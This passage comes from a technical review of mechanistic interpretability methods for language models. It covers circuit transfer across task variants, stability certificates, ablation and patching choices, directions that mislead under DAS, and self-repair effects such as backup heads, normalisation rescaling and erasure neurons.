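| Prompts without distractors | 82.7% | 80.4% |
| Prompts with distractors | 88.9% | 92.4% |
| Full model | 88.4% | 98.7% |

In each row, a circuit keeps 96% or 97% of its accuracy when the prompts change, and the paper reports this as successful transfer. But the full model is more accurate on the prompts with distractors. In the last column, the circuit from the prompts without distractors scores 12 points lower than the circuit extracted for that test. Rai's group compares circuits within a column, so by its method probably only one of the two circuits would transfer.

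For the frequency bands, the average gap is the same whether one compares rows or columns, so the main result still holds, but individual pairs can look different. In the 1.4B model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on the two more common bands, while circuits from the common bands scored only 72% on the rarer ones. The paper attributes the difference to the circuits for rare words being larger. Most of the other study's failures are also one-way transfers of this kind.

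The result also depends on the circuit's size limit and the measure used. When a circuit may contain only 5% of the edges, those useful mainly for another variant are dropped first, even if the model uses one mechanism throughout. A circuit can also lose most of the logit difference without changing its answer. If the full model's logit difference is 4 and the circuit's is 1, faithfulness is 0.25 (taking the empty circuit as 0), but the circuit still gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one. A study that scores accuracy could count this as a success, while one that scores logit differences would count it as a failure.

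Both studies suggest that edge overlap is a poor guide to whether circuits transfer, so it can't replace a transfer test. In the second study, the median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, and 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways. Even 0.45 is higher than the 0.37 overlap between circuits that mostly worked on each other's bands in Pythia 1.4B. These numbers aren't strictly comparable, because they come from different models and circuit sizes.

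To settle the remaining disagreement, researchers would need to vary word frequency and task wording while keeping the model and extraction method fixed, and see whether the failed transfers disappear as the circuits get larger. If they do, the small circuits were probably incomplete versions of one mechanism.

### What a stability certificate covers

If repeated extractions disagree, one option is to keep only the parts they reliably agree on. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) does this with a mathematical guarantee. Its method extracts a circuit 1,000 times, each time after deleting a random part of the dataset. It certifies a component as part of the circuit if more than, say, 95% of runs include it, and as outside the circuit if more than 95% exclude it. Otherwise the method abstains and leaves the component out.

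In the experiments on images, each example had a 60% chance of being deleted. Suppose someone replaces one image in the dataset. In 60% of the runs that image was absent anyway, so those runs give the same result as before. The component's inclusion rate can therefore fall by at most 40 percentage points, from above 95% to above 55%, which is still a majority. With two replaced images, both are absent in only 36% of runs, and the rate could fall to 31%. The guarantee therefore covers one change. In general, for a threshold $\tau$ and deletion probability $p$, the number of changes it covers is

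$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

where a change means adding, removing or replacing one example. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

The proof shows only that a majority of runs would still agree with the decision about a certified component after $r$ changes. This is weaker than the theorem, which states that the decision itself stays the same. If agreement fell to 55%, the method would abstain when rerun, so a single change could remove a component from the certified circuit.

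For language tasks in GPT-2 small, the guarantee covers 8 to 59 changes to a set of 100 prompts, so it doesn't extend to an entirely new set. To reach 59, the method deletes each prompt with a probability of 99%, which leaves an average of one prompt per run and none in about 37% of runs ($0.99^{100}$). The guarantee for 59 changes therefore depends heavily on what the extraction method does with one prompt or an empty dataset.

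The certificate also does not cover accuracy on new inputs, which Anani and colleagues measured separately. On the IOI task, certified circuits had 58% fewer edges than ordinary ones and matched their accuracy. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen to fool image classifiers, certified circuits scored 94% and ordinary ones 60%.

However, the full model scored only 7% on those photographs. A circuit that explains the model should fail where the model fails, and these don't. This is partly because the group extracted one circuit per class, such as "African crocodile", and tested it only on images of that class, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100%. The high scores may show that the circuits have kept features of the right class, but they are not evidence of faithfulness. Certified circuits also beat the full model on shifted prompts in the harder version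 of IOI, 91% to 79%. For the language tasks, the group also chose the settings for each test by how well those settings scored on that same test.

A certificate is still useful for the narrower purpose of showing that the circuit doesn't depend on a handful of unusual examples. But if every prompt in the dataset shares a misleading pattern, the method will certify the parts that respond to the pattern, because they will be stable.

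### A procedure for testing circuits

1. **Check the full model on each condition.** In the tests by Rai's group, GPT-2 small got 98.8% of ordinary IOI sentences right, but only 68.4% when an added sentence mentioned the other name again and 60.8% with three people. A circuit that does badly on those variants may only be reproducing the model's own mistakes.

2. **Extract several circuits per condition, each from fresh prompts.** Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three, and at least five for models with a billion or more parameters. Keeping only the edges found in most extractions gives a more reliable circuit. The extraction settings should come from a separate mixed condition and stay the same throughout, so that differences in settings can't cause differences between circuits. This can be expensive, since the work on the 75 circuits took about 736 GPU-hours.

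3. **Score every circuit on held-out prompts from every condition, at the edge level.** The results should include the full model, the empty circuit and random circuits of the same size. It also helps to repeat the test at two or three circuit sizes.

4. **Read the worst prompts.** For each condition, rank the prompts by how far the circuit's output is from the full model's, and look at the worst 20 or so for something they have in common. Any pattern needs confirming on new prompts written to fit it. As with random samples of pretraining text, a small test set can miss rare failures.

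5. **Run the same procedure on a known difference.** Two unrelated tasks make an easy control, such as arithmetic and entity binding in Llama. A harder one is better if the claim concerns subtle differences, for example a small model trained to use two routes that share some components. If the procedure can't separate conditions that are known to differ, finding no difference elsewhere means nothing.

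The table below uses invented numbers to show two possible outcomes for prompts of types A and B. In both, the circuit extracted from A and the circuit extracted from B share 40% of their edges, and circuits extracted repeatedly from the same type differ in accuracy by up to 3 points.

| Circuit extracted from | Same mechanism: tested on A | Same mechanism: tested on B | Different mechanisms: tested on A | Different mechanisms: tested on B |
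|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 85% | 92% | 31% |
| B | 90% | 87% | 24% | 87% |
| Full model | 98% | 93% | 98% | 93% |
| Empty circuit | 3% | 2% | 3% | 2% |

In the first case, type B prompts are harder than type A for the full model as well as for the circuits. The A circuit falls from 92% on type A to 85% on type B, but even the B circuit reaches only 87% on type B. That 2-point gap between the circuits is within the variation between repeated extractions, and so is their gap on type A. The two circuits are interchangeable on these prompts, although they share fewer than half their edges.

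In the second case, each circuit scores at least 56 points lower on the other input type than that type's own circuit does. Before concluding that the mechanisms differ, the researcher should let both circuits grow to, say, twice the size. If the A circuit then reaches 85% on type B, it was probably missing some edges. If it stays near 31%, separate mechanisms are the better explanation, although a large enough circuit will include both. The cross-type scores are also well above those of the empty circuit, so the two mechanisms may share some steps.

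Two shortcuts would hide the difference. Source-level scoring might raise both low scores to around 90%, because the two circuits could use many of the same heads with different connections. A single circuit extracted from a mixture of A and B could score about 90% on both types in either case.

Suppose instead that the A circuit scores 86% on type B, but the B circuit scores only 60% on type A. One-way results like this were the most common among the task variants. Type A may need everything type B needs and something more, such as keeping track of a third person. To look for the extra part, the researcher can add the edges found only in the A circuit to the B circuit, a few at a time, and check which ones raise the score on type A. If those edges also raise the score on type B, they are probably general-purpose edges that the B extraction dropped.

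## Choosing what to remove and what to put in its place

Every circuit score in the last section depended on what the researchers substituted for the connections they cut. An ablated component still has to output something, so the researcher must choose a replacement value and the set of inputs used to obtain it. These choices can change which component looks important.

Suppose a model has to choose between "is" and "are", and we measure the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Head A adds 5 to this difference when the subject is plural and 1 when it is singular. Head B adds 6 in both cases. If half the subjects are plural and the rest of the model doesn't react, each ablation changes the difference by these amounts:

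| Ablation | Head A, plural | Head A, singular | Head B, plural | Head B, singular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −5 | −1 | −6 | −6 |
| Mean | −2 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Resample from the opposite number | −4 | +4 | 0 | 0 |

Zero ablation makes head B look more important, while mean and resample ablation show that it does nothing to tell singular from plural. These results are compatible because the methods measure different things. Zero ablation measures the effect of removing the head's whole output, including the part that is the same on every input, so it is the right test for someone who plans to delete the head to make the model smaller. Mean ablation measures whether the head's variation around its average matters. Resample ablation measures the effect of whatever differs between two inputs, so it suits a claim about a specific piece of information, provided the inputs differ only in that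 information.

Patching measures a difference in a component's contribution, while removal measures the whole contribution. Khemais (2026) points out in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* that neither quantity limits the size of the other when components' contributions simply add up. Head B contributes 6 but has a difference of 0, while a head that contributes +2 to plurals and −2 to singulars has a difference of 4.

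Zero ablation needs no extra data. Mean ablation needs a reference set, and the result depends on which set is used. Resample ablation needs matched prompts and usually several draws per prompt, because a single replacement can be unusual. Mean ablation can also hide a head's effect when the measure uses a fixed pair of words, as here. Head A's −2 and +2 average to zero, so the head appears to have no effect unless the researcher scores the two cases separately or measures the change towards the right answer.

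### When zero and mean ablation name different heads

A small test on Gemma 2 2B produced exactly this kind of disagreement. The experimenter had found an SAE feature that responds to the second occurrence of a repeated word, and wanted to know which attention head in the same layer drives it. The table shows how much the feature's activation changed when the experimenter ablated each of four heads:

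| Head | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | About 0% | +14% |

Of the four heads, head 3 clearly lowers the feature most under zero ablation. Under mean ablation, none of them lowers it, and the largest effect is an increase from ablating head 2. The two methods agreed on a different feature, which fell by about 30% when head 6 was ablated with either one.

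The zero-ablation result may be an artefact, since a head's output is never exactly zero when the model runs normally, or mean ablation may have missed a real effect. The averages came from the same 2,000 prompts as the test, all of which contain a repetition. If head 3 signals a repetition equally strongly on all of them, its average output still carries that signal, and mean ablation removes nothing relevant. An average over text with and without repetitions would help to separate the two explanations. The test covered only one layer of one model and didn't try resample ablation.

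### Activations the model never produces

Mean ablation avoids an all-zero output, but an average can be just as unnatural. A toy network in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows this, although the paper uses it to make a different point. Inputs of class A produce one of two activations, (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0). The network gives them scores of 0.25 and 0.5, and any positive score means class A. With the paper's weights, the average of the two, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), scores exactly 0, so the network doesn't classify it as A.

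Resample ablation uses a value that the component actually produced, but it may combine that value with other activations in a new way. Grant and colleagues prove this for patching single coordinates. Suppose the natural activations of a class fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre, outside the disc. Trying enough pairs will also give a point outside any other shape, except a box aligned with the coordinates.

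They also tested three common methods in real models and found that all three moved activations measurably away from their natural distribution. One method adds the average difference between two classes to an activation, and another replaces an activation with its SAE reconstruction. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), trains a direction or subspace so that swapping its value between two inputs changes the output as the researcher's hypothesis predicts. The paper doesn't conclude from this that the methods' findings are wrong.

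Whether the shift matters depends on the claim. A shift in directions that the later layers don't use is harmless to a claim about the output. A shift undermines a claim about how the model normally works if it activates what the paper calls a hidden pathway, a unit or direction that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output when active.

The toy network has such a pathway. Class B activations are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), and both score 0. Adding the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), makes the network classify both as class A. The first activation's whole score then comes from a hidden unit that is inactive on every natural input. The second activation's score comes from a unit that class A inputs also use, so only the first success has the wrong cause.

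As a check, the paper moves the patched activation to the nearest point between natural class A activations and tests whether the decision stays the same. The decision changes, which the paper takes as confirmation that the hidden pathway was responsible. But for both patches the nearest point is the class A average, which scores 0, so the second patch would fail this check too. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general method for telling harmful shifts from harmless ones.

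### Removing a direction

Sometimes a researcher wants to remove a property, such as grammatical number, and leave the rest of the component alone. The usual way is to train a linear probe for the property and project out its direction. If $w$ is that direction with length 1, the activation $x$ becomes

$$x' = x - (w \cdot x)\,w$$

and the probe's dot product with it is then zero on every input. The set of all vectors with that property is the probe's nullspace. A newly trained probe can often still read the property from what is left, so iterative nullspace projection repeats the step. It trains a second probe on the projected activations, projects out that direction too, and continues until a new probe does no better than guessing.

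A two-dimensional example shows why one round of removal is rarely enough. Suppose each of two coordinates averages +1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 1 in the first coordinate and 2 in the second. The best linear probe gives the first coordinate four times as much weight as the second and has an AUROC of 0.94. After that probe's direction is projected out, a new probe still has an AUROC of 0.70. In the second coordinate, 71% of the original gap between the singular and plural averages remains, so a model with a later layer that reads only that coordinate could go on using the property almost as before.

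Repeating the projection until linear probes fail doesn't guarantee that the property is gone either. If the property were encoded as whether two coordinates have the same sign, a linear probe could be at chance from the start. The procedure would then stop before removing anything, even though a later MLP could easily compute the property. Other token positions may also hold a copy of the property. So if the behaviour survives the removal, the researcher has learned only that the model doesn't need those directions at that point in the network, not that it doesn't use the property.

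Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, report a related result. They used DAS to find a direction that switches a model's answer, and then searched again with that direction and the largest principal components off limits. (This restricts the search but leaves the directions in the activations, so it isn't quite the same as projecting them out.) The table gives the share of examples on which the new direction still switched the answer in Pythia 6.9B, averaged over layers, positions and seeds:

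| Task | 1 component excluded | 4 excluded | 32 excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 30.4% | 27.2% | 1.1% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 32.7% | 18.7% | 8.5% |
| IOI | 23.8% | 8.8% | 2.4% |

Liu and Chen think the most likely explanation is that the real signal spans more than a few directions. Someone who had removed only the first direction and seen little change could easily have concluded that the model didn't use the property.

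Projecting out many directions can also cause the opposite mistake, because it damages other features. In the earlier example with three directions at 120 degrees, projecting out f1 lowers the reading of f2 from 1 to 0.75. If performance drops after 50 rounds, the property may have had little to do with it. Removing 50 other directions that carry a similar amount of the activations' variation is a useful control. After the removal, the researcher should train new probes, including a nonlinear one, and test them at later layers as well.

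### A patch that works through units the network doesn't use

An intervention can also create an effect where the model has no mechanism. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives a small example. A network takes a number $x$, computes the hidden state $(x, 0, x)$, and multiplies it by the output weights $(0, 2, 1)$, so its output is $x$. The first hidden unit has an output weight of 0, so it can't affect the output. The second could affect it but is always 0, so only the third carries $x$ to the output.

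Patching along a single direction $v$ replaces the activation's component along $v$ with its value on another input and leaves everything perpendicular to $v$ unchanged:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\,v$$

Take $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which involves only the first two units, and patch from an input $x'$ into an input $x$. The result is

$$h_{\text{patched}} = \left(\frac{x + x'}{2},\ \frac{x' - x}{2},\ x\right)$$

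and the output is $2 \cdot \frac{x' - x}{2} + x = x'$. With $x = 1$ and $x' = 5$, the hidden state goes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output from 1 to 5. The patch has exactly the effect that a patch of the third unit would have, although it never touches that unit.

Patching along $v$ has an effect only because $v$ combines two units, neither of which would change the output if patched alone. The first unit differs between the inputs, and the output depends on the second. Because $v$ points equally along both units, the patch adds half of the first unit's difference to the second unit, setting it to 2, a value it never takes on natural inputs. Replacing both units completely gives (5, 0, 1) and an output of 1. Patching the whole pair therefore correctly shows no effect, while patching one direction within it shows a full effect.

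An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes to only 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its neuron space have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues argue that any MLP layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream probably contains a misleading direction, even if the MLP plays no part in the task.

They looked for one in the IOI task. The model's attention heads pass on a signal about which position the repeated name had in the first clause. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction carrying this signal in two places, the layer 8 MLP, which Wang's group had found unimportant, and the residual stream just after it. They then tested each direction on names and templates that DAS hadn't seen:

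| Patch | Fall in logit difference | Model gives the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Part of it that can affect the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Part of it that the name movers read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

(A fall of more than 100% means that the model now prefers the wrong name on average.)

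The MLP direction behaves like the toy example. It removes nearly half of the logit difference, but most of the effect disappears when the patch uses only the part of the direction that can change the MLP's output, and patching the whole layer slightly helps the model. The residual stream direction passes both tests. When the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, DAS found a direction with a stronger effect than the original. This is good evidence that the MLP direction's effect comes from the layer's position in the model, so we can infer little from it about what the layer learned.

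Their other case was factual recall in GPT-2 XL, such as making the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". DAS again found MLP directions that changed the answer, but the effect vanished when they used only the readable part of the direction or patched the whole layer. They also showed that ROME, which edits a fact by changing one MLP's weights, is nearly equivalent to this kind of intervention in layers 20 to 35. That may explain why other researchers found that ROME works even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored.

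### The reply, and what is still in dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, agree in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that such directions will be common, but they reject the word "illusion". They think the examples show ordinary facts about distributed representations, because natural activations vary in many directions, including some that later layers ignore, and nothing requires a representation to avoid the ignored ones.

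Their main technical objection is that Makelov's test also fails a direction that everyone accepts. In the toy network, the third unit is the direction (0, 0, 1). The part of it that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that vector from 5 into 1 raises the output to only 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect.

However, this result depends on leaving the vector at its shortened length. Rescaled to length 1, the vector has its full effect and gives an output of 5. A footnote in the reply says that rescaling, which Makelov's code does, would make the failure worse, but working through the patch directly gives the opposite result. The "illusory" direction keeps 40% of its effect at the shortened length, twice as much as the accepted direction, and all of it after rescaling. Because the toy network has a single output, its output weights respond to only one direction, and the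 part of every other direction that affects the output points along it. This test therefore can't separate good directions from bad ones in the toy network, but it can in GPT-2, where the MLP writes to 768 dimensions.

Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from real models. They would judge a direction by how often patching it produces the predicted answer, and they regard 4.2% as a failure to find anything. They point out that if a model's probability for the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference drops by about half although the probability has barely changed. That is a fair warning about percentages, but the average logit difference on these sentences was about 3.3, so losing nearly half of it is a substantial change. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so one of them can matter without being able to flip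 the answer alone.

The objection to the factual recall case is stronger. The researchers trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction trained that way may only force one particular answer, and Wu and colleagues doubt it would work on any other fact.

On the IOI task, both groups reject the MLP direction and accept the one in the residual stream, so they disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. When Wu's group repeated the experiment, patching produced the predicted answer about 4% of the time in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream, and the group concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about name position. Wu's group relies on how often patching produces the predicted answer on new examples, after training on many. Makelov's group instead relies on comparisons with the readable part of the direction and with the whole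 component. It also recommends searching in the residual stream, because all the information at a position has to pass through it.

Researchers haven't settled how to treat a direction that gives the predicted answer on new examples but depends on parts of the activation that normally have no effect. Makelov's group acknowledges that the MLP might really contain two signals that cancel out, and that a patch along one direction would separate them. The group thinks this is unlikely because the same coincidence would have to occur in many layers. The toy network can't be used to settle the question, because rotating its coordinates makes the "illusory" direction look like the one that carries the signal. In a real transformer, a similar rotation would have to mix an MLP's neurons with the residual stream.

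### Testing with planted pathways

Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in four language models to create a known right answer to test against. The pathways are inactive on all the benchmark prompts, so the models behave as before, and switching the pathways off shows which patches depended on them. In GPT-2 small, DAS trained with the more visible kinds of pathway present switched the answer on 87% to 91% of held-out "he"/"she" examples, but planted pathways supplied most of the effect in at least 90% of those successes. On subject–verb agreement, where GPT-2's own signal is strong, planted pathways supplied most of the effect in at most about 7% of successes.

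So even if patching a direction usually produces the predicted answer on new examples, which is the measure Wu's group prefers, the direction may not belong to the model's own mechanism. Following Makelov's advice about where to search isn't enough either, because these patches were all in the residual stream. Measuring the distance between patched and natural activations didn't help detect patches that worked through a planted pathway. On the "he"/"she" task, these patches were often closer to natural activations than legitimate ones were, and two standard distance measures detected them with AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46, below the chance level of 0.5.

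Testing further downstream worked better. Liu and Chen reran each patch while forcing later MLP neurons to stay within the range they have on natural inputs with the same answer, and measured how much of the effect disappeared. This detected wrong-mechanism successes with an AUROC of 0.82 or higher when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of their normal range, but the AUROC fell as low as 0.39 when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural. In GPT-2, adding a penalty for unnatural downstream activations to DAS's training partly fixed the problem. It cut the share of "he"/"she" successes that relied on the visible pathways from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%.

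In the original models, which had no planted pathways, the downstream check flagged at most 0.8% of the successes of ordinary patching and unrestricted DAS. This is encouraging, but in the planted tests the same check caught at most 2.6% of the cases where every neuron stayed in range. Liu and Chen also didn't patch inside MLP layers, where Makelov's group found its misleading directions, so their figure doesn't measure how common such directions are.

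## Measuring how much later components make up for a removal

Even with a well-chosen replacement value, an ablation can understate a component's importance when changes later in the network offset some of the damage. Researchers call this self-repair whatever the cause, though some causes have little to do with repair.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues found the first clear case, the backup name movers, while mapping the IOI circuit. They ablated the name movers by replacing their outputs with averages over sentences containing three unrelated names, computed separately for each template. The backup heads made the circuit harder to find, because searching after an ablation can turn up different heads than searching the intact model.

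The group suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages spare capacity. McGrath and colleagues then found the same behaviour in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind language model trained without dropout. Dropout may still contribute to self-repair in GPT-2, but self-repair can occur without it.

McGrath's group gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and measured the importance of each attention and MLP layer in two ways. They measured the layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer. They also measured the total effect of resample ablation, which replaces the layer's output with outputs it produced on other prompts, in this case 15 of them.

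The direct effect was larger than the total effect for most prompts and layers, and the two measures agreed poorly except in the late layers. In two examples the paper shows in detail, attention layer 20 raised the answer's logit more after an earlier attention layer was ablated, while the other attention layers barely changed. Several later MLPs that had been lowering the answer's logit lowered it less after the ablation. The group named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads.

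The group measured the compensation by adding up the changes in the direct effects of all later layers. In the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the removed direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the compensation. This figure measures how closely the compensation tracked the removed effect, not how much of the loss was restored. If later layers always restored exactly half of the loss, the removed effect would explain 100% of the variance. The response also changed with depth, from mostly attention layers writing more to mostly MLPs suppressing less.

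A total effect of zero means something different for each of these two responses. If a later component always cancels what an earlier one writes, the earlier one's contribution never reaches the output, so ablating it changes nothing. If a later component compensates only after the ablation, the earlier one's contribution did reach the output, and the later component has replaced it.

### A formula for self-repair

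Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers and factual prompts to single attention heads and ordinary text. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where Δlogit is the total change in the logit of the correct next token and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's direct effect on it. Suppose the head has a direct effect of 0.5. After resample ablation with unrelated text, its new direct effect is close to zero, so ΔDE is about −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, which is 60% of the loss.

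For a head that lowers the correct logit, such as a negative name mover, the signs reverse, and compensation gives a negative number. For a head that raises the correct logit, a negative number means that later components contribute less to that logit once the head is removed, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage.

They ablated each head of Pythia 1B in turn on 1 million tokens from the Pile, the model's training dataset. For many heads, the logit fell by less on average than the head's direct effect. They saw the same in other Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama. Most heads have a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so the comparison between models used the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was highest.

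The repair was incomplete, so ablating these heads still left a small but noticeable loss. This is fairly good news for circuit research because a few heads usually matter much more than the rest, and they may stay at the top of the ranking even if their importance is greatly underestimated. Heads near the threshold for inclusion are the most likely to be missed.

The repair was also uneven. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 individual tokens for four heads in Pythia 410M. Two heads showed repair on average but varied greatly from token to token. Head 20.14 had large direct effects with no clear relation to how much the logit changed. On some tokens the repair exceeded the direct effect, so the model did better without the head. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism.

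### Repair that comes from rescaling

Some heads in the last layer of Pythia 1B also showed self-repair, although no later heads or MLPs could compensate for their removal. (Pythia models run each layer's attention heads and MLP in parallel, so the last MLP doesn't receive the last heads' output.) The only step left is normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a scale $S$ proportional to its length.

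Let $z$ be the final residual stream and $L$ the unembedding vector for the correct token, so that the logit is $z \cdot L / S$. Ablating a last-layer head changes its output by $\Delta H$ and the scale to $S'$. The new logit is

$$\text{logit}' = \frac{z \cdot L + \Delta H \cdot L}{S'} = \frac{S}{S'}\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

because ΔDE is $\Delta H \cdot L / S$, measured with the original scale. Subtracting the original logit gives

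$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the ablation shrinks the scale so that $S/S'$ is 1.02, the original logit is 15, and ΔDE is −0.5. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The formula for self-repair gives 0.29, or 58% of the lost direct effect, even though no later component has changed its output.

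The scale tends to shrink because a head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, while its replacement usually doesn't. Rushing and Nanda measured this for head 11.2 of Pythia 160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest. The scale fell on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zero-ablating another last-layer head could even raise the correct logit when that head had been raising it.

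The size of this effect depends on whether a study measures a single logit or the difference between two. Normalisation multiplies all the logits, which were centred to average zero, by the same factor, so it changes the difference between two logits by the same proportion. A 2% change is 0.30 for the single logit of 15, but only 0.07 for the average logit difference on IOI sentences, which is 3.56. A study that uses logit differences may therefore miss part of the self-repair found with single logits.

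Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, but they treat this as a rough indication. For each token, they divided the repair from rescaling by the head's direct effect, and some ratios were enormous because the direct effect was close to zero. They therefore kept only the top 2% of tokens and clipped each ratio between 0 and 100%. An average of 30% could mean that rescaling made up for the whole effect on three tokens in ten and did nothing on the others.

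The paper also describes the figure as 30% of self-repair, which is a different quantity. If later changes offset 60% of the lost direct effect and rescaling alone offsets 30% of it, rescaling accounts for half of the self-repair.

### Erasure neurons

In the second mechanism, a later component normally cancels part of what an earlier one writes. Suppose an early head adds 1.0 to the correct logit and a later neuron that reads the head's output subtracts 0.7, for a net contribution of 0.3. If ablating the head also removes the neuron's subtraction, the logit falls by only 0.3. The formula then gives 0.7 of self-repair, although no other component has taken over the head's job.

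McGrath's group had seen this repair in whole MLP layers, and Rushing and Nanda traced it to individual neurons. They ablated head 10.11, which comes just before the last MLP in Pythia 160M, and identified the neuron that contributed most to the repair on each token. That neuron's direct effect on the correct logit was usually negative before the ablation and less negative after it, even though the layer as a whole nearly always raised that logit.

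A few neurons can do much of the compensating. On more than 40% of the tokens tested in Llama 7B, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in the last MLP made up for at least 10% of a head's direct effect. But the procedure picks the neuron that compensated most on each token after the fact, which makes the compensation look simpler than it is. Rushing and Nanda estimate that roughly 40% of the neurons in the layer changed a little, and that many of these changes cancelled out. The neurons that mattered most also varied between prompts. For head 10.11, no neuron ranked in the top ten on more than 16% of tokens.

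Erasure doesn't explain why the backup name movers can copy names. Rushing and Nanda suggest, more speculatively, that each layer refines a draft of the prediction in the residual stream. Several heads can then do the same job, and once one has done it, the others have less to do. As evidence, they found that the backup heads began copying names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. The backups also sometimes copy names on more general text with nothing ablated. However, some kinds of head, such as previous-token heads, don't seem to have backups.

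### Changing the signal by degrees

An ordinary ablation compares only two conditions, with and without the original signal, so it can't distinguish a backup that switches on when the signal disappears from a component whose contribution always varies in proportion to the signal. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that most apparent repair is of the second kind, and test this by changing the signal in steps.

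Four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged whether statements were true or false. Each true statement was paired with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which the paper calls the core, had a large effect on the verdict. Replacing these neurons' activations with those from the paired statement cut the model's margin in favour of the right answer by 53% to 57%.

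Ahmad and colleagues conclude from this that the core carries more than half of the effect. But a swap reverses a signal instead of removing it, so swapping every activation in the model would cut the margin by 200%. The core accounts for a little over a quarter of that 200%.

Suppose a core neuron's activation is $a$ on a statement and $a'$ on its partner. With $m$ the midpoint between them and $\Delta = a' - a$, replacing the activation with any value $v$ gives a dose of

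$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

The original activation has a dose of +1, the partner's has −1, and the midpoint, which says nothing about which statement is true, has 0. If the two activations are 3 and 1, the midpoint is 2. Zero ablation then gives a dose of −2, which reverses the signal at twice its natural strength. The usual ablations are therefore points on this scale that the researcher hasn't chosen:

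| Replacement | Dose |
|---|---|
| Zero | Depends on how far zero is from the midpoint |
| Average over a balanced set | Near 0 on average, but up to 5.1 in size on single pairs in this study |
| Value from a random prompt of the same task | Near +1 (almost no change) or near −1 (full reversal), depending on the prompt drawn |

This could explain some of the unevenness in self-repair, because the same method produces different doses on different prompts. When the paper applied the scale to the IOI task, mean ablation produced a dose outside the natural range of −1 to +1 on 40% of pairs for head 9.6 and 8% for head 9.9.

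### Counterweights and relays

The next step was to measure how much a later component contributes at each dose. Ahmad and colleagues replaced the component's activation with its value on the partner statement, with the core at the same dose on both, and recorded how much the margin fell. They call this contribution $E$ and propose that within the natural range it follows a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

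Here, *own* is the contribution when the core carries no information about the answer, and γ is the change in contribution per unit of dose. As the core's signal weakens, a component with a positive γ (a relay) contributes less because it passes that signal on, while one with a negative γ (a counterweight) contributes more.

A neuron in layer 38 of Gemma 2 shows how a component that opposes the core can look like a backup for it. On true statements, the neuron lowered the margin by 1.42 in the intact model and raised it by 0.47 when the core was fully reversed. At full reversal, it restored 17% of what the swap had removed on true statements and 25% on false ones. The neuron may have been opposing the core's signal all along, which lowers the margin when the core favours the right answer and raises it when the core favours the wrong one.

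The paper tested 81 directions in later layers, each a single neuron or a direction within the output of a head or MLP. It chose them using only the model's weights, selecting those that made words related to truth and falsity more or less likely. Sixty-eight had slopes reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the threshold.

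A direction's slope also tended to be larger when its input weights lined up more closely with what the core writes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. This alignment doesn't predict whether the slope is positive or negative.

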